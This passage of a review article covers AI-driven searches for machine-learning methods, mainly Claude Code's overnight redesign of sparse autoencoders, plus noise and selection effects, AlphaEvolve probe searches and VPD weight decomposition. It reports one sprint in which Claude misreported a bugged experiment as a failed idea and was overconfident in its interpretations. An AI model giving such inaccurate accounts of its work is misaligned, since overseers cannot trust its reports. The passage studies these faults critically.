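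The data include several known difficulties for SAEs. The feature directions overlap because there are far more features than dimensions. Some features tend to occur together. Two thirds of the features form trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" only if "animal" is. The SAE has only 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because SAEs for real models are probably too narrow as well. Training an SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

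Two scores measure success. F1 measures whether each latent is active at the right times. The software pairs a latent with the feature whose direction is most similar, then computes

F1 = 2 × hits / (times the latent fired + times the feature was active)

If a feature is active in 100 vectors and its latent fires on 110, of which 90 contain the feature, the latent's F1 score is 180/210, or 0.86. The benchmark averages the F1 scores of all latents.

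MCC (mean correlation coefficient) measures how closely the latents' directions match the features' directions. The software pairs latents with features one to one, so two latents can't match the same feature, and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A cosine of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees.

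No existing design did well on both scores. The best, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic regression probes, simple classifiers that learn from labeled examples, to detect the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes' average F1 was 0.974. Chanin had not thought an SAE could reach that level, because it gets no labels.

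### BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

The basic SAE keeps few latents active by adding a penalty to the loss. A BatchTopK SAE instead computes a reading for every latent on every input in a batch, keeps the largest ones and sets the rest to zero. With a batch of 1,024 inputs and a target K of 25, it keeps the 25,600 largest readings. Each input therefore uses 25 latents on average, but a complicated input can use more and a simple one fewer.

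A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, also orders its latents from general to specific. Training adds up several reconstruction errors:

L = ‖h − ĥ₁₂₈‖² + ‖h − ĥ₅₁₂‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖h − ĥ₄₀₉₆‖²

Here ĥ₁₂₈ is the reconstruction from the first 128 latents alone, ĥ₅₁₂ uses the first 512, and so on. Because the first 128 latents have to give a rough reconstruction on their own, they tend to learn common, general features. This helps with features that form trees. An ordinary SAE can use one fewer active latent by folding "dog" into the latent for "golden retriever", so that the "dog" latent doesn't activate on golden retrievers. This is harder when the "dog" latent has to contribute to a reconstruction that leaves out the more specific latents.

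### One task file in a loop

Chanin put the instructions in a file called TASK.md and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a loop, prompting it each time to follow them. Each turn of the loop was a "research sprint", in which Claude came up with an idea, wrote the code, trained SAEs and wrote a report. It could read the earlier reports, search for papers online and look through Chanin's own collection of SAE code. While the loop ran, Chanin edited a list of ideas in the task file, and Claude read the new version in the next sprint.

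In the searches with GPT-4 and o3-mini, the language model wrote a function with fixed inputs and outputs, and separate software did the rest. Claude ran the whole outer loop, including choosing experiments and interpreting results. This gave it more freedom but also meant that no separate program decided which ideas had worked. Chanin's edits make it harder to tell how much Claude could have done alone.

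Claude raised F1 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimated the limit on MCC by training a decoder with 4,096 directions on the true feature activations, simulating a perfect encoder. This decoder reached about 0.87, so Claude's SAE closed about two thirds of the gap between the starting MCC and the estimated limit. The limit is below 1 because 12,288 features have no latent of their own. Reconstruction error falls when a latent's direction tilts toward features that often occur with its own, so the decoder learns mixed directions even with a perfect encoder. Chanin suspects that exceeding 0.87 at this width would require a new reconstruction loss.

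### The five changes

| Change | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Annealed K | Starts with more active latents and lowers K steadily to the target | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
| Detached levels | Stops some of the nested errors from changing the inner latents | An option in Chanin's code, and a hint in the task file |
| LISTA encoder | Corrects the first set of readings once | A 2010 paper that Claude found |
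| TERM loss | Gives more weight to badly reconstructed inputs | An SAE paper that Claude found |
| Sorting by frequency | Reorders the latents by how often they fire | Chanin's idea, which Claude implemented |

Annealing K was already established practice. Chanin compares it to Anthropic's advice for training another type of SAE, and a commenter on the post pointed out that the Llama Scope project had used it for SAEs on language models.

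In an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents appear in all four reconstructions, so all four errors affect their training. With the detached levels in Claude's version, the errors at 512 and 2,048 latents no longer affect the training of those first 128, but the error of the full reconstruction still does.

TERM (tilted empirical risk minimization) replaces the average loss over a batch with

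L = (1/t) · log( average of exp(t · ℓᵢ) )

where ℓᵢ is the loss on input i and t is a small number. The effect is to weight each input by exp(t · ℓᵢ). With Claude's value of about 0.002, an input with a loss of 400 counts 1.8 times as much as one with a loss of 100. The paper had used this loss for SAEs that specialize in rare concepts, not as a general improvement. Claude found that a small t helped anyway, though Chanin calls the gain very minor.

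Sorting latents by frequency means that a latent's position in the list no longer determines how general it must be, as it does in an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. If latent 3,000 learns a common feature, ordinary training pushes it to unlearn the feature so that an earlier latent can learn it instead. With sorting, the latent keeps the feature and moves up the list. Latents that never fire move to the outermost level, where training can revive them more easily.

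Chanin credits the LISTA encoder with a few percentage points of the gain but does not divide the rest among the other four changes. By this report's grades, the LISTA encoder is a recombination and the other four are variants. All five keep the basic form of an SAE, in which a few active directions add up to the reconstruction.

### One refinement step by hand

LISTA comes from an older method. Classical sparse coding solves a small optimization problem for every input, while an SAE computes its code in a single pass. As *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, the SAE gives up some precision for speed. One classical solver, ISTA (iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), repeats the update

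z ← S( z + η · Dᵀ(h − Dz) )

The term in parentheses, h − Dz, is the residual, the part of h that the current code doesn't reconstruct. The update measures how well each direction matches the residual and adds these scores, scaled by a small step size η, to the code. S then shrinks all the values and sets small ones to zero. LISTA (learned ISTA), which Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun published in 2010, turns a fixed number of these steps into layers of a network and learns their matrices. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), LISTA needs 10 to 20 layers to match more than 100 steps of a fast classical solver.

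Claude used only one such step. Its encoder computes the usual readings a, keeps the largest to get a code z, and then corrects the readings:

a ← a + 0.3 · U(h − c − Dz)

BatchTopK then selects again from the corrected readings. U, D and c are the SAE's own encoder, decoder and offset.

For example, an SAE could have three latents with directions (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its encoder uses the same directions, all offsets are zero, and it keeps two latents for each input. If the input contains feature 1 at strength 2 and feature 3 at strength 1, then h = (2, 0, 1).

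| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| First reading | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Code after the first selection | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Correction | −0.22 | −0.36 | +0.30 |
| Corrected reading | 1.78 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Code after the second selection | 1.78 | 0 | 1.30 |

Feature 2 is absent, but its direction overlaps with feature 1's, so latent 2 gets a value of 1.2 and is selected instead of latent 3. The first code reconstructs the input as (2.72, 0.96, 0), which leaves a residual of (−0.72, −0.96, 1). The first two entries are negative because latents 1 and 2 together overshoot the input, and the third is positive because neither latent reconstructs that dimension. The correction lowers latent 2 and raises latent 3, so the second selection picks the right pair. The squared error falls from 2.44 to 0.14, and F1 improves because one false positive and one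 false negative disappear.

Chanin was surprised that this worked when Claude trained the encoder and decoder together, since the original LISTA only learned to imitate a solver whose dictionary was already fixed. In later tests with Claude, using more than three steps, a learned step size or separate matrices for each step improved reconstruction but made the latents worse. This fits what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each based on the residual left by the earlier choices. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but recovered the features less well. A more powerful encoder can apparently use overlaps between feature directions to reconstruct the input without recovering its features.

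Extra steps may have done badly for a simpler reason. The code in Chanin's post computes the first residual correctly, but on each further step it subtracts the whole new reconstruction from the old residual instead of from the input. In the example, the correct second residual would be (0.22, 0, −0.3), which raises latent 1 slightly toward its correct value. The code instead gives (−2.5, −0.96, −0.3), which cuts latent 1 from 1.78 to 1.03. The error has no effect when there is only one step. Chanin presents the code as a simplified version, so the program that Claude ran may not contain this error.

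### A second run and a different answer

About two weeks before Chanin's post, Bart Bussmann, the lead researcher behind both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, had given the same task to a group of Claude agents. As Bussmann reported in a comment on Chanin's post, they reached an F1 of 0.989 with another method, called leave-one-out refinement. It works on a finished SAE and needs no retraining. For each active latent i, with strength zᵢ and direction dᵢ, it computes

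scoreᵢ = (h − ĥ) · dᵢ + zᵢ‖dᵢ‖²

This measures how well the latent's direction matches what would be left unexplained if that latent were removed. The method sets latents that score below a threshold to zero. In the example above, latent 1 scores 1.28 and latent 2 scores 0, so the method removes latent 2, the false one. It can't bring back latent 3 because it only removes latents. It therefore suits an SAE that lets too many latents fire, and Bussmann reports that it removed about a third of the active latents.

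Both runs improved the first code by checking it against the residual. This is some evidence that the one-pass encoder is the weak point, but both runs used Claude, which may tend to propose this idea. Leave-one-out refinement doesn't change the decoder, so it can't change MCC. An F1 near 1 means the latents fire at the right times, but their directions can still be mixtures of features.

Bussmann's score is also higher than the probes' 0.974. The two averages cover slightly different sets of features, but an SAE could do better than the probes because a probe only multiplies the input by one set of weights and applies a threshold. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove for a simple model of the data that no encoder of this form can compute the exact probability that a feature is present if its direction partly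 overlaps with another's. The best weighting depends on which other features are active, and an encoder that checks the residual can take them into account. The probes' score is therefore a useful reference but not an upper limit.

### Noise or specialization?

One commenter on Chanin's post objected that Claude had optimized directly on its evaluation. When the commenter used AlphaEvolve to design probes, they found that a large early improvement came from "climbing randomness", meaning that the search had selected lucky runs. That project kept a held-out dataset for its main results. The commenter suspected that many reported gains from automated research are noise, since an AI system can try far more ideas than a person can. In another agent's search, the last improvement was a change of random seed.

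Chanin agreed that there is probably a lot of this in automated research, including the SAE experiment, and warned against using the changes on real models without proper tests. But Chanin thought such a search would be worthwhile even if 90% of its output were noise, as long as the rest included something insightful or gave people new ideas.

Luck can't explain most of the 0.09 gain in F1. For most of the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with five random seeds per setting, the spread was too small to see on their graph. Luck could more easily explain small gains such as TERM's. Specialization is the larger concern, because every sprint used a model with the same 16,384 features, overlaps and frequencies, and the final scores come from that model too. Specialization also made VAD-CFR's volatility tracking look useful until researchers tested it on other games.

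Chanin also suspected that Claude had fitted its design too closely to this one model, and planned to build a set of synthetic models with different properties. A commenter suggested varying how the features correlate and how often they fire, and having a second Claude look for settings that make the new design fail. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have tested the standard designs on such variations, changing the overlap, correlations, firing rates and tree depth. Matryoshka SAEs generally kept their lead in F1 and MCC. No such test of Claude's design seems to have appeared by December 2026.

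### The test on real language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because a design that fails on such convenient data is unlikely to work on a real network. Success on the benchmark is much weaker evidence that a design will work on a real network. Every feature in the data is a straight direction, which may not be true of some features in real models, and nobody knows how strong the correlations or overlaps between features should be.

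*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test for SAEs trained on real models. Its developers used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics. They found that gains on the measures researchers had been using did not reliably lead to better results in practice. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, did slightly worse on those measures but much better at separating concepts.

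Chanin tried Claude's changes on this benchmark, but the results were inconclusive. With a step size of 0.3, the LISTA encoder seemed to break on language models. With smaller steps, Chanin couldn't tell its effect from noise. Chanin was almost certain that sorting by frequency was an improvement, but could not prove it. Properly testing a single change requires several random seeds and sparsity levels, and can easily cost more than $1,000 in compute. Claude could search on the synthetic data, where training an SAE takes 20 minutes, but not on real models.

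The metrics also disagreed, with one called TPP rising while another called SCR fell. Both remove selected latents and measure what happens to classifiers trained on the activations:

- SCR (spurious correlation removal) starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents for gender are removed.
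- TPP (targeted probe perturbation) removes the latents that matter most for recognizing one class, such as one profession. It measures how much more this harms the classifier for that class than the classifiers for others.

Two months later, Chanin audited the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and concluded that researchers should not use TPP or SCR. The audit scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. When TPP removed 50 latents, its average score was 0.094, and two single scores had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. When TPP and SCR removed 500 latents, both scores fell as an SAE trained, as if training made it worse. The conflict between TPP and SCR in March is therefore very weak evidence about Claude's changes.

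The other metrics were better but still weak. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. A researcher who trained each version once would usually have picked a winner by chance. Claude's smaller changes are about the same size as the differences between these versions. The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few latents are enough to recognize a concept, averaged over 113 datasets. With one latent, a score difference as small as 0.004 exceeds the noise, so this metric would be a good choice for retesting Claude's design.

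### Later work on iterative encoders

Research since March gives some support to the idea behind the LISTA encoder, though not to Claude's version specifically. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that deep LISTA-type encoders need too much compute at the scale of language models. This is less of a problem for Claude's encoder, because its single extra step only roughly doubles the computation.

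Extra ISTA steps alone may not help if the dictionary is poor. Vafaii and colleagues summarize a study in which adding steps to trained BatchTopK SAEs improved reconstruction but barely changed probing scores. In controlled experiments, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that replacing the encoder with a classical solver did not close the gap in recovering features, because the SAE had learned the wrong dictionary directions. Claude trained the dictionary with the extra step in place, so the directions could adapt to it.

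Vafaii and colleagues, including Chanin, went further in October 2026 with a method called BeFOND. For each input, it estimates the probability that each latent is active and updates these estimates repeatedly, instead of using a trained encoder. An active latent lowers the estimates of other latents that would explain the same part of the input, much as latent 1 should rule out latent 2 in the example. A different rule for training the dictionary helps it learn rare features about as fast as common ones.

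On synthetic data with 768 dimensions and 4,096 latents, BeFOND's MCC was about 0.81, and a Matryoshka SAE's was 0.76. When the same features shared only 256 dimensions, removing the interactions between latents cut BeFOND's MCC from 0.69 to 0.28. This is good evidence that such interactions matter when features overlap heavily. Claude's design had a higher MCC, 0.84, on data with 768 dimensions and the same number of features. But nobody has tested the two methods side by side, and the Matryoshka baselines in the two studies differ by about 0.02.

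BeFOND also outperformed other SAEs on a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. With 524,288 latents, its accuracy at recognizing concepts from a single latent was 0.789, compared with 0.774 for the Matryoshka SAE. The gap was larger on RAVEL, which tests whether changing some latents alters one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without disturbing others. BeFOND scored 0.827, and the best conventional SAE trained on the same amount of text scored 0.748. Both gaps are several times larger than the noise Chanin measured for these metrics. BeFOND needs more computation than an ordinary SAE. Its designers started from a mathematical principle rather than from a search, and used AI tools for some derivations and code.

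### Claude as a researcher

Chanin was most impressed by Claude's ability to find and use papers from neighboring fields. Chanin had never heard of LISTA, but thought it would be an obvious idea to an expert in both modern SAEs and classical dictionary learning. The commenter who raised the problem of noise added that SAE researchers had already discussed such algorithms in 2024 and had used a classical solver in place of the encoder. Claude's addition was the single step, trained together with a Matryoshka SAE.

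Chanin also saw two faults. Claude was too confident in its interpretations and rarely considered other explanations for a result. In one sprint, a bug kept the new code from running, and Claude reported that the idea had failed. It found the mistake only after Chanin asked it to check. A similar mistake led GPT-4 to drop label smoothing in the DiscoPOP search. Claude also kept building on the first things that worked instead of trying very different ideas, probably because it read its own earlier reports. Chanin suggested hiding those reports or choosing ideas in a separate session.

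Newer models still misinterpret results. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and asked them to find the latent for it among the 131,072 in an existing SAE. The agents wrote test sentences and measured which latents responded. The best agents' choices separated the concept from similar text almost as well as latents chosen by experts, scoring 92.9 against 98.9. When the researchers used the chosen latents to push the model's output toward the concept, the best agent scored 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts. The agents often designed sensible comparisons but misread the results.

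Some of these faults may be easier to fix in the software around the model. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs several coding agents in parallel on machine-learning research. One agent proposes a hypothesis and a list of checks without running anything, and another writes the code and must show that the code passes them. The system can also periodically clear the agents' shared memory, keeping only the best program, so that old results don't steer every new idea. After the search, it removes the new parts of the winning program one at a time and can retest them with several random seeds. Its checks require the search and the final evaluation to use different data.

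## What the searches have in common and how far to trust their gains

Most of the winning programs in these searches combine known parts, and few of the studies tested their gains well enough to rule out luck. The table compares the seven cases and an eighth, from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve at Google DeepMind to search for activation probes. These probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations.

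| Case | What the proposer could change | Candidates | Search score | Held-out test | Baseline | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoPOP | A preference loss | About 100 | GPT-4's grades on 80 questions | New questions and tasks, but the results helped pick the winner | Strong | Recombination |
| o3-mini's functions | A drift function or an optimizer | Tens | Return on one robot task or four games | Other tasks, with learning rates tuned on them | Standard | Variants and recombinations |
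| CG-FPD, DF-CWP-CP | A whole training procedure | About 240 per island | Best return on five control tasks | Five new tasks, with constants tuned on them | Weak on at least one task | Recombinations |
| RLDiscover | Up to five parts of SAC, PPO or DQN | About 230 per search | Return on one task | Eight new tasks for each of four programs | Weak, then strong in a repeat | Variants and recombinations |
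| VM-AV-GRPO | GRPO's advantage, loss and penalties | 63 | Six mathematics benchmarks | None | GRPO only | Recombination |
| VAD-CFR | Three classes of CFR+ | One AlphaEvolve run | Exploitability on four games | 14 other games | Strong | Recombination |
| Claude's SAE | Anything in the experiment | About two days of work | F1 and MCC on one synthetic model | Inconclusive, on real models | Strong | Four variants, one recombination |
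| AlphaEvolve's probes | The probe's architecture | About 2,500 | Weighted error on validation data | New prompts, partly of the same kinds | Strong | Recombination |

### The best of 100 equal candidates

A search score is a candidate's true quality plus noise from the random seed and the particular questions used for scoring. Suppose that 100 candidates all have the baseline's true accuracy of 50%, and that their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. Each candidate has a 0.6% chance of scoring 52.5% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 1 − 0.9938¹⁰⁰, or about 46%. On average, the top score is 52.5%, although no candidate is better than the baseline.

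The same rule holds for any noise level. With 100 equal candidates and normally distributed noise, the expected excess of the winner is 2.5 standard deviations, so noise of 0.3 points gives a false gain of 0.75 points, and noise of 4 points gives 10. The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Equally good candidates | Expected excess of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
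| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 2,500 | 3.50 |

A graph of the best score so far would therefore rise steeply at first and then flatten, even in a search that found nothing.

Real candidates differ in quality. If their true qualities have standard deviation t and the noise has standard deviation s, then on average a fraction t² / (t² + s²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. That fraction is 50% when s equals t and 20% when s is twice t. Averaging each candidate's score over four training runs halves s, which would raise the 50% to 80%.

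This can be applied roughly to the DiscoPOP search. The two DPO models that Lu and colleagues scored had nearly the same recipe, and their scores differed by 0.078. Two runs typically differ by about √2 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the noise is roughly 0.055. If all 100 candidates had been copies of DPO, the best would have scored about 0.14 above the average. The winner, DBAQL, scored 0.09 above DPO. One pair of models is very little to estimate noise from, and the two recipes may have differed slightly. But even if the standard deviation were only 0.025, chance alone would account for a lead of 0.06. DBAQL also failed on new questions, as one would expect if it won largely by luck.

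### AlphaEvolve's search for probes

Kramár and colleagues measured the noise in their probe study much more thoroughly. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a language model read each request. The researchers trained them mostly on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much, but the probes also had to work on inputs of up to about a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

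The seed program was an attention probe, which gives each token a score and a weight and outputs the weighted average of the scores. In a long input, the harmless tokens can outweigh a short harmful passage. Suppose the 10 tokens of a harmful passage each score +5, the other 990 tokens each score −1, and the weights are equal. The average is −0.94, so the probe misses the passage. The researchers designed two remedies by hand. One, called MultiMax, takes the highest token score instead of the average. The other averages the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest window average. Both give +5 in this example.

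AlphaEvolve received only the attention probe and generated about 2,500 architectures in a single run. It scored each one by the largest of several weighted error rates on validation data, with the heaviest weight on false alarms about ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues examined two of the programs, one from early in the run and one from the end. AlphaEvolve had arrived at the idea behind MultiMax in both. The early program is MultiMax with a learned weight for each of the probe's parallel scorers. The final program adds gates that scale the token scores, uses the lowest score as well as the highest, and has two extra penalties in its loss.

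For the main comparison, the researchers trained every design with 100 random seeds, kept the probe with the lowest validation error and measured that probe's error on test data.

| Probe | Designed by | Test error | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | People | 3.53% | 87.9% |
| Early program | AlphaEvolve | 2.87% | 7.8% |
| Final program | AlphaEvolve | 2.53% | 4.8% |
| Attention with sliding windows | People | 2.64% | 3.0% |
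| The same, with MultiMax at test time | People | 2.50% | 1.7% |

AlphaEvolve's final program clearly improved on its starting program but only tied with the human designs. When Kramár and colleagues resampled the 100 seeds many times, the human-designed sliding-window probe beat the AlphaEvolve probe in 51% of the comparisons. The test slightly favored AlphaEvolve, because its search was scored partly on long inputs, while the human-designed probes were given long inputs only in the final test. On public classification tasks with a different language model, where the training and test data were similar, the AlphaEvolve probe and the plain attention probe had practically the same median score. The gain seems to be specific to long inputs and other shifts between training and use.

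Validation error fell sharply at the start of the AlphaEvolve run. Kramár and colleagues believe that much of this drop came from "climbing randomness", since some seeds happen to suit the search score. They also note that the final programs beat the attention probe by less on test data than on validation data. They reduced the noise by training each candidate with several seeds.

Results from 100 seeds show how much the choice of seed can change the test error. For the attention probe, the median seed had a test error of 3.8%, and the seed chosen on validation data had 3.5%. The seed that did best on the test data had 1.8%, lower than every classifier in the main comparison, including Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.04%. Someone who trained this probe 100 times and reported the best test result would seem to have halved the error without changing the design. If the errors were normally distributed,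 the 2-point gap between the median and the best of 100 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, much larger than the 0.1-point difference between the AlphaEvolve probe and the sliding-window probe.

Choosing a good seed for a probe on validation data is legitimate and slightly useful, because the developers can deploy that exact probe. But users of a learning algorithm will train new models with their own seeds, so a lucky run doesn't help them.

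### Fresh seeds, a locked test set and a strong seed program

Retraining the winner and the baseline with fresh seeds removes the luck in the winning run's score. The RLDiscover team (Li and colleagues) retrained their PPO and DQN winners because the search had saved only one score for each. The new scores were lower on seven of nine tasks, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale where 1 is roughly a full score. The team attributes the drop to selection, since each winner had the highest of many scores. The drop was small partly because only five finalists competed in the last stage, where the expected excess from selection is about 1.2 standard deviations rather than 2.5, and because each finalist's score was already an average over three runs. But the retraining mostly used the same three seed numbers as the last stage, so it was a weaker check than retraining with new seeds.

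Smaller gains take more training runs to detect. If two algorithms each get n runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of s · √(2/n), where s is the standard deviation across runs. For a gain g to be twice this error, each algorithm needs n = 8 · (s/g)² runs. A gain as large as s needs 8 runs of each algorithm, and a gain half as large needs 32. Most studies of the winning algorithms here used three to five runs, or only one.

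Researchers also need to repeat the search itself. RLDiscover's main result on HalfCheetah, starting from the team's own SAC code, was a score of 0.604, or a return of 9,054. In the ablation study, three more searches with the same method, task and starting code averaged 0.763, or a return of about 11,400. Part of this gap may be selection noise, but searches that start from the same code can clearly reach very different scores. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind name this as a limitation of VAD-CFR, which came from a single AlphaEvolve run. Nobody knows whether another run would produce the same warm start or discounts.

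Using fresh random seeds does not address specialization to the training tasks. The games used to develop VAD-CFR have no random noise, yet two of its mechanisms helped mainly on the four training games. Researchers can detect such specialization with a locked test set, which they open only once, after making every other choice, but few of the studies had one. Lu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both picked their winners partly using the same results they reported for them. Alfano and colleagues point out that the DiscoPOP search worked directly on the final task, while their own search used simulated robots before they moved to language models. Their approach keeps the final task out of the search, but it works only if what helps on robots also helps on language models.

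A locked test set can still be too similar to the training set. The Google DeepMind team notes that the training and test games for VAD-CFR share three families, so the main result mostly measures transfer between games of the same family.

Starting a search from a strong program helps avoid counting a repair as a discovery. Much of RLDiscover's gain came from such repairs. The starting code also influenced where its searches ended. On the nine tasks that RLDiscover searched from both its own code and good open-source code, the programs evolved from the open-source code did better on six, about the same on two and worse on one. Gains over a strong baseline are usually small, so confirming them takes more training runs.

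None of these checks can repair a badly designed search score. In RLDiscover, a program that never reached the goal in MountainCar scored 0.908 out of 1 because of how the scores were scaled, so the search could barely distinguish failure from success. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to write prompts that attack language models. Some of the early prompts were so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring code counted the missing responses as successes. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with small runs, tracking measurements that the search doesn't optimize, and fixing the scoring before a longer search.

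### Which parts might be new

The same few operations appear in almost every winner. DiscoPOP blends two losses, RLDiscover's SAC programs blend two critics, and SHOR-PSRO blends two ways of mixing strategies. VAD-CFR and Claude's SAE change a known setting on a schedule during training. The AlphaEvolve probe replaces an average with a maximum, a change the researchers had also made by hand.

VAD-CFR's fading prediction is perhaps the strongest candidate for a new and useful idea. But the main ablation removed the whole prediction rather than keeping it at a constant strength, so it doesn't show that the fading helps.

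PM-PSRO, the simplified version of SHOR-PSRO, contains another candidate. Ordinary regret matching compares what each strategy earns with what the current mix earns. PM-PSRO compares it with the plain average over all strategies in the population. Suppose three strategies earn 3, 2 and 1, and the current mix uses only the first. The regrets are 0, −1 and −2, while PM-PSRO's values are +1, 0 and −1, so the best strategy keeps gaining. PM-PSRO did slightly better than SHOR-PSRO on games outside the search, and it needs no schedules. However, the subtraction comes from the projection dynamic, a known method in evolutionary game theory. It is also unclear how much credit AlphaEvolve deserves, because people did the simplifying. There is no proof that PM-PSRO converges to an equilibrium.

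The other unusual parts have weaker support. DiscoPOP's hump seems to be an accident, RLDiscover's shifting value estimates have a close precedent, and Claude's correction step has worked only on synthetic data. No ablation shows what DF-CWP-CP gains from its term for situations where the agent's actions matter.

The least familiar mechanisms, such as VAD-CFR's volatility tracking, were often the ones that failed to transfer or that nobody tested separately. Prompts may encourage such mechanisms. Late in the probe search, comments in the code began to describe ideas such as "Holographic Attention", and Kramár and colleagues suspect this was because one of their prompts asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. The final program worked, but most of its advantage probably comes from taking the maximum, because the early program also did that and already caught most of the long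 attacks.

### Stronger models, more candidates and wider interfaces

Sygkounas and colleagues made the only direct comparison of modern proposers in the seven cases. Both of their GPT-5.2 searches scored higher than both of their Claude 4.5 Opus searches. If the models were equally good, one of them would take the top two places a third of the time, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. But the gap between the models is much larger than the difference between searches with the same model, so GPT-5.2 was probably better in this setup. They analyzed only GPT-5.2's programs, so the comparison doesn't cover novelty. RLDiscover, from October 2026, doesn't help compare proposers because its team withheld the name of the one it used.

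Scoring more candidates helped little. In the RLDiscover ablations, a search that scored about 230 SAC programs with short, single-seed training runs averaged 0.728 over four tasks. A search with the same compute that fully trained only 13 programs averaged 0.700, and one that trained about 50 for a medium length averaged 0.691. These differences are smaller than some of the variation between repeated searches. Over all eight combinations of task and algorithm, none of the five reduced versions of the method differed significantly from the full one. In the probe search, the test error fell from 2.87% for the early program to 2.53% for the final one, but the final program was much more complicated.

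*AutoPref* (July 2026) describes a language model that writes preference losses for networks that solve combinatorial problems, such as finding short delivery routes. The paper deliberately uses a simple loop and attributes its success to the structure of the search, which moved through stages, checked how each loss behaved and used short training runs. That may be right, but the paper used only a simple loop, so it can't show that a more elaborate one would do no better.

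Wider interfaces have had mixed results. In the comparison by Goldie and colleagues, o3-mini wrote good optimizers when it had 8 inputs but failed with 20, unless it started from Adam. For DQN on the LunarLander task, RLDiscover averaged 0.752 over three searches when it began by editing one part of the algorithm at a time, and 0.465 with the same number of candidates when every edit rewrote the whole program. The difference was much smaller on the SAC tasks.

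The searches that could change more did not get higher grades for novelty either. GPT-5.2 could write entire training procedures but produced recombinations. Claude could change anything in its experiments but kept the basic form of the sparse autoencoder. These cases differ in model, task and budget, so comparing them can't isolate the interface's effect on novelty. That would require running the same proposer on the same task with a narrow and a wide interface, then comparing the winners' novelty as well as their scores.

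## Could such a search produce a new way to decompose networks?

In May 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a method designed by people that splits a network's weights rather than approximating its activations with a dictionary (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). This method helps show how far a search would have to go beyond the sparse autoencoder.

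### Splitting the weights

A weight matrix W turns one vector of activations into another. VPD writes each matrix as a sum of much simpler matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column U and one row Vᵀ. It takes the dot product of the input with V and multiplies U by the result. If V = (1, 1, 0) and U = (0, 2), the input (3, −1, 5) gives 3 − 1 = 2, and the subcomponent adds (0, 4) to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle find mechanisms that work on features in superposition. Δ is what remains of the matrix after subtracting the sum of its subcomponents.

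On any one input, a network seems to use only some of its weights. VPD trains a second network, the causal importance function, to predict which ones. For each subcomponent and token, this second network outputs a number g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent at that token should not change the model's output, and 1 means that removing it should change the output.

VPD tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask m, a number between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. VPD always treats the remainder Δ as unimportant. It then runs the model with the masked weights and measures the KL divergence between the model's new output and its original output. This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

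The full loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

- **Stochastic reconstruction** is the KL divergence when the software draws the masks at random.
- **Adversarial reconstruction** is the KL divergence when gradient ascent picks the masks that do the most damage.
- **Importance minimality** is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens, where p is a positive constant. It makes the method use few subcomponents at a time.
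- **Frequency minimality** multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + the sum of that subcomponent's gᵖ over the batch). It adds an extra cost for subcomponents that matter often.
- **Delta-L2** is a penalty on the size of Δ.

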